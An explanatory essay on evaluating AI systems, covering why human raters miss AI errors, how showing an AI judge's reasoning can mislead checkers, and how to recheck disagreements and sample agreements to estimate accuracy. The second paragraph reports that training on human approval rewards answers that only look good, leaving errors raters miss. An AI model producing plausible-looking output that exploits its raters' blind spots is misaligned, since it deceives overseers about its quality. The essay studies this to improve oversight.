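*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites research in which people judged AI-generated faces to be more realistic than real ones, so a vote could choose the synthetic face as the real one. This is partly because developers train the generating network against a second network that separates real faces from synthetic ones, so the first network learns to produce faces that are hard to tell from real ones.

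Training a model on human approval can have a similar effect. Jain and colleagues warn that when people can't judge output reliably, their ratings may reward answers that only look good. The mistakes that remain after such training are those raters tend to miss, so a second group of similar raters would probably miss them too. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes one reason, which is that its evaluators often skimmed for familiar keywords. Their scores stayed mostly positive even when an answer was biased, contradictory or out of date.

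Choosing different readers can help more than adding similar ones. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) found that frequent users of language models recognised AI-written articles well. People who rarely or never used such models did poorly and were overconfident, so weighting votes by confidence would have given them too much influence.

Checkers' accuracy also depends on what they are shown. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, showing people the AI rater's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI rater was right, with no sign of harm where it was wrong. Once the same pool of people had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and people who saw the reasoning, verdict and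 confidence together did worse than when they worked alone.

Pooled human judgements can improve on the answers of a stronger system when people work from evidence and can find the items where the system is weak. Having people vote on whether the system's answers look right is much less reliable.

### Checking disagreements and some agreements

The natural way to improve a test is to recheck the items on which the machine and the labels differ, and often the label turns out to be wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges that look for errors in answers based on source documents. People reviewed 25 cases that counted as false alarms by the judge under the automatic labels. None was clearly a false alarm. Of the 25, 22 contained a different genuine error, two had a wrong label and one was unclear.

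Rechecking only the disagreements favours the machine. Each correction either raises its score or leaves it unchanged, while mistakes it shares with the labels still count as right answers. The reviewers for *Eval-Pair Matrix* therefore also examined 31 cases where the judge and the label agreed there was no error. They found no missed errors. By the rule of three, if *n* checks find no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so 31 clean cases only rule out an error rate above about 10%.

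The reviewers should not know which answer came from the machine, or whether the machine and the human label disagreed. The organiser can mix agreements with disagreements and ask reviewers to judge each item afresh from the best available source, such as a sharper scan or the biopsy report. In *Wrong but Useful* (2026), two people checked reference answers separately without seeing the automatic verdict, and the researchers overturned an answer only if both objected. This rule prevents one mistaken reviewer from changing the results, but it leaves some real errors in place, so the researchers also recalculated their results with one objection being enough to overturn an answer.

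Suppose a machine and a pair of typists agree on 9,800 of 10,000 records. Reviewers check all 200 disagreements and a random 600 of the agreements, and find that three of the 600 are wrong. At that rate of 0.5%, about 49 of the 9,800 agreements would be wrong.

| | Records | Machine right | Typists right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements, all checked | 200 | 90 | 80 |
| Agreements, estimated from 600 | 9,800 | about 9,751 | about 9,751 |
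| Total | 10,000 | about 98.4% | about 98.3% |

Without the sample of agreements, the machine would appear to be 98.9% accurate. Finding three errors in 600 also gives only an imprecise estimate, so the machine's true accuracy could plausibly be between 97.5% and 98.8%. If errors are more likely on some pages, such as faded ones, the organiser can sample those pages more heavily and then weight the results by how common they are.

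No sample of records can reveal an entry that is missing from both versions. To find those entries, someone has to transcribe a few whole pages from scratch or use a check that doesn't depend on reading the entries. The physician directory makes such a check possible because it prints the number of physicians for some towns. If the printed number is 212 and the two versions together contain only 209 different physicians for that town, three are probably missing from both.
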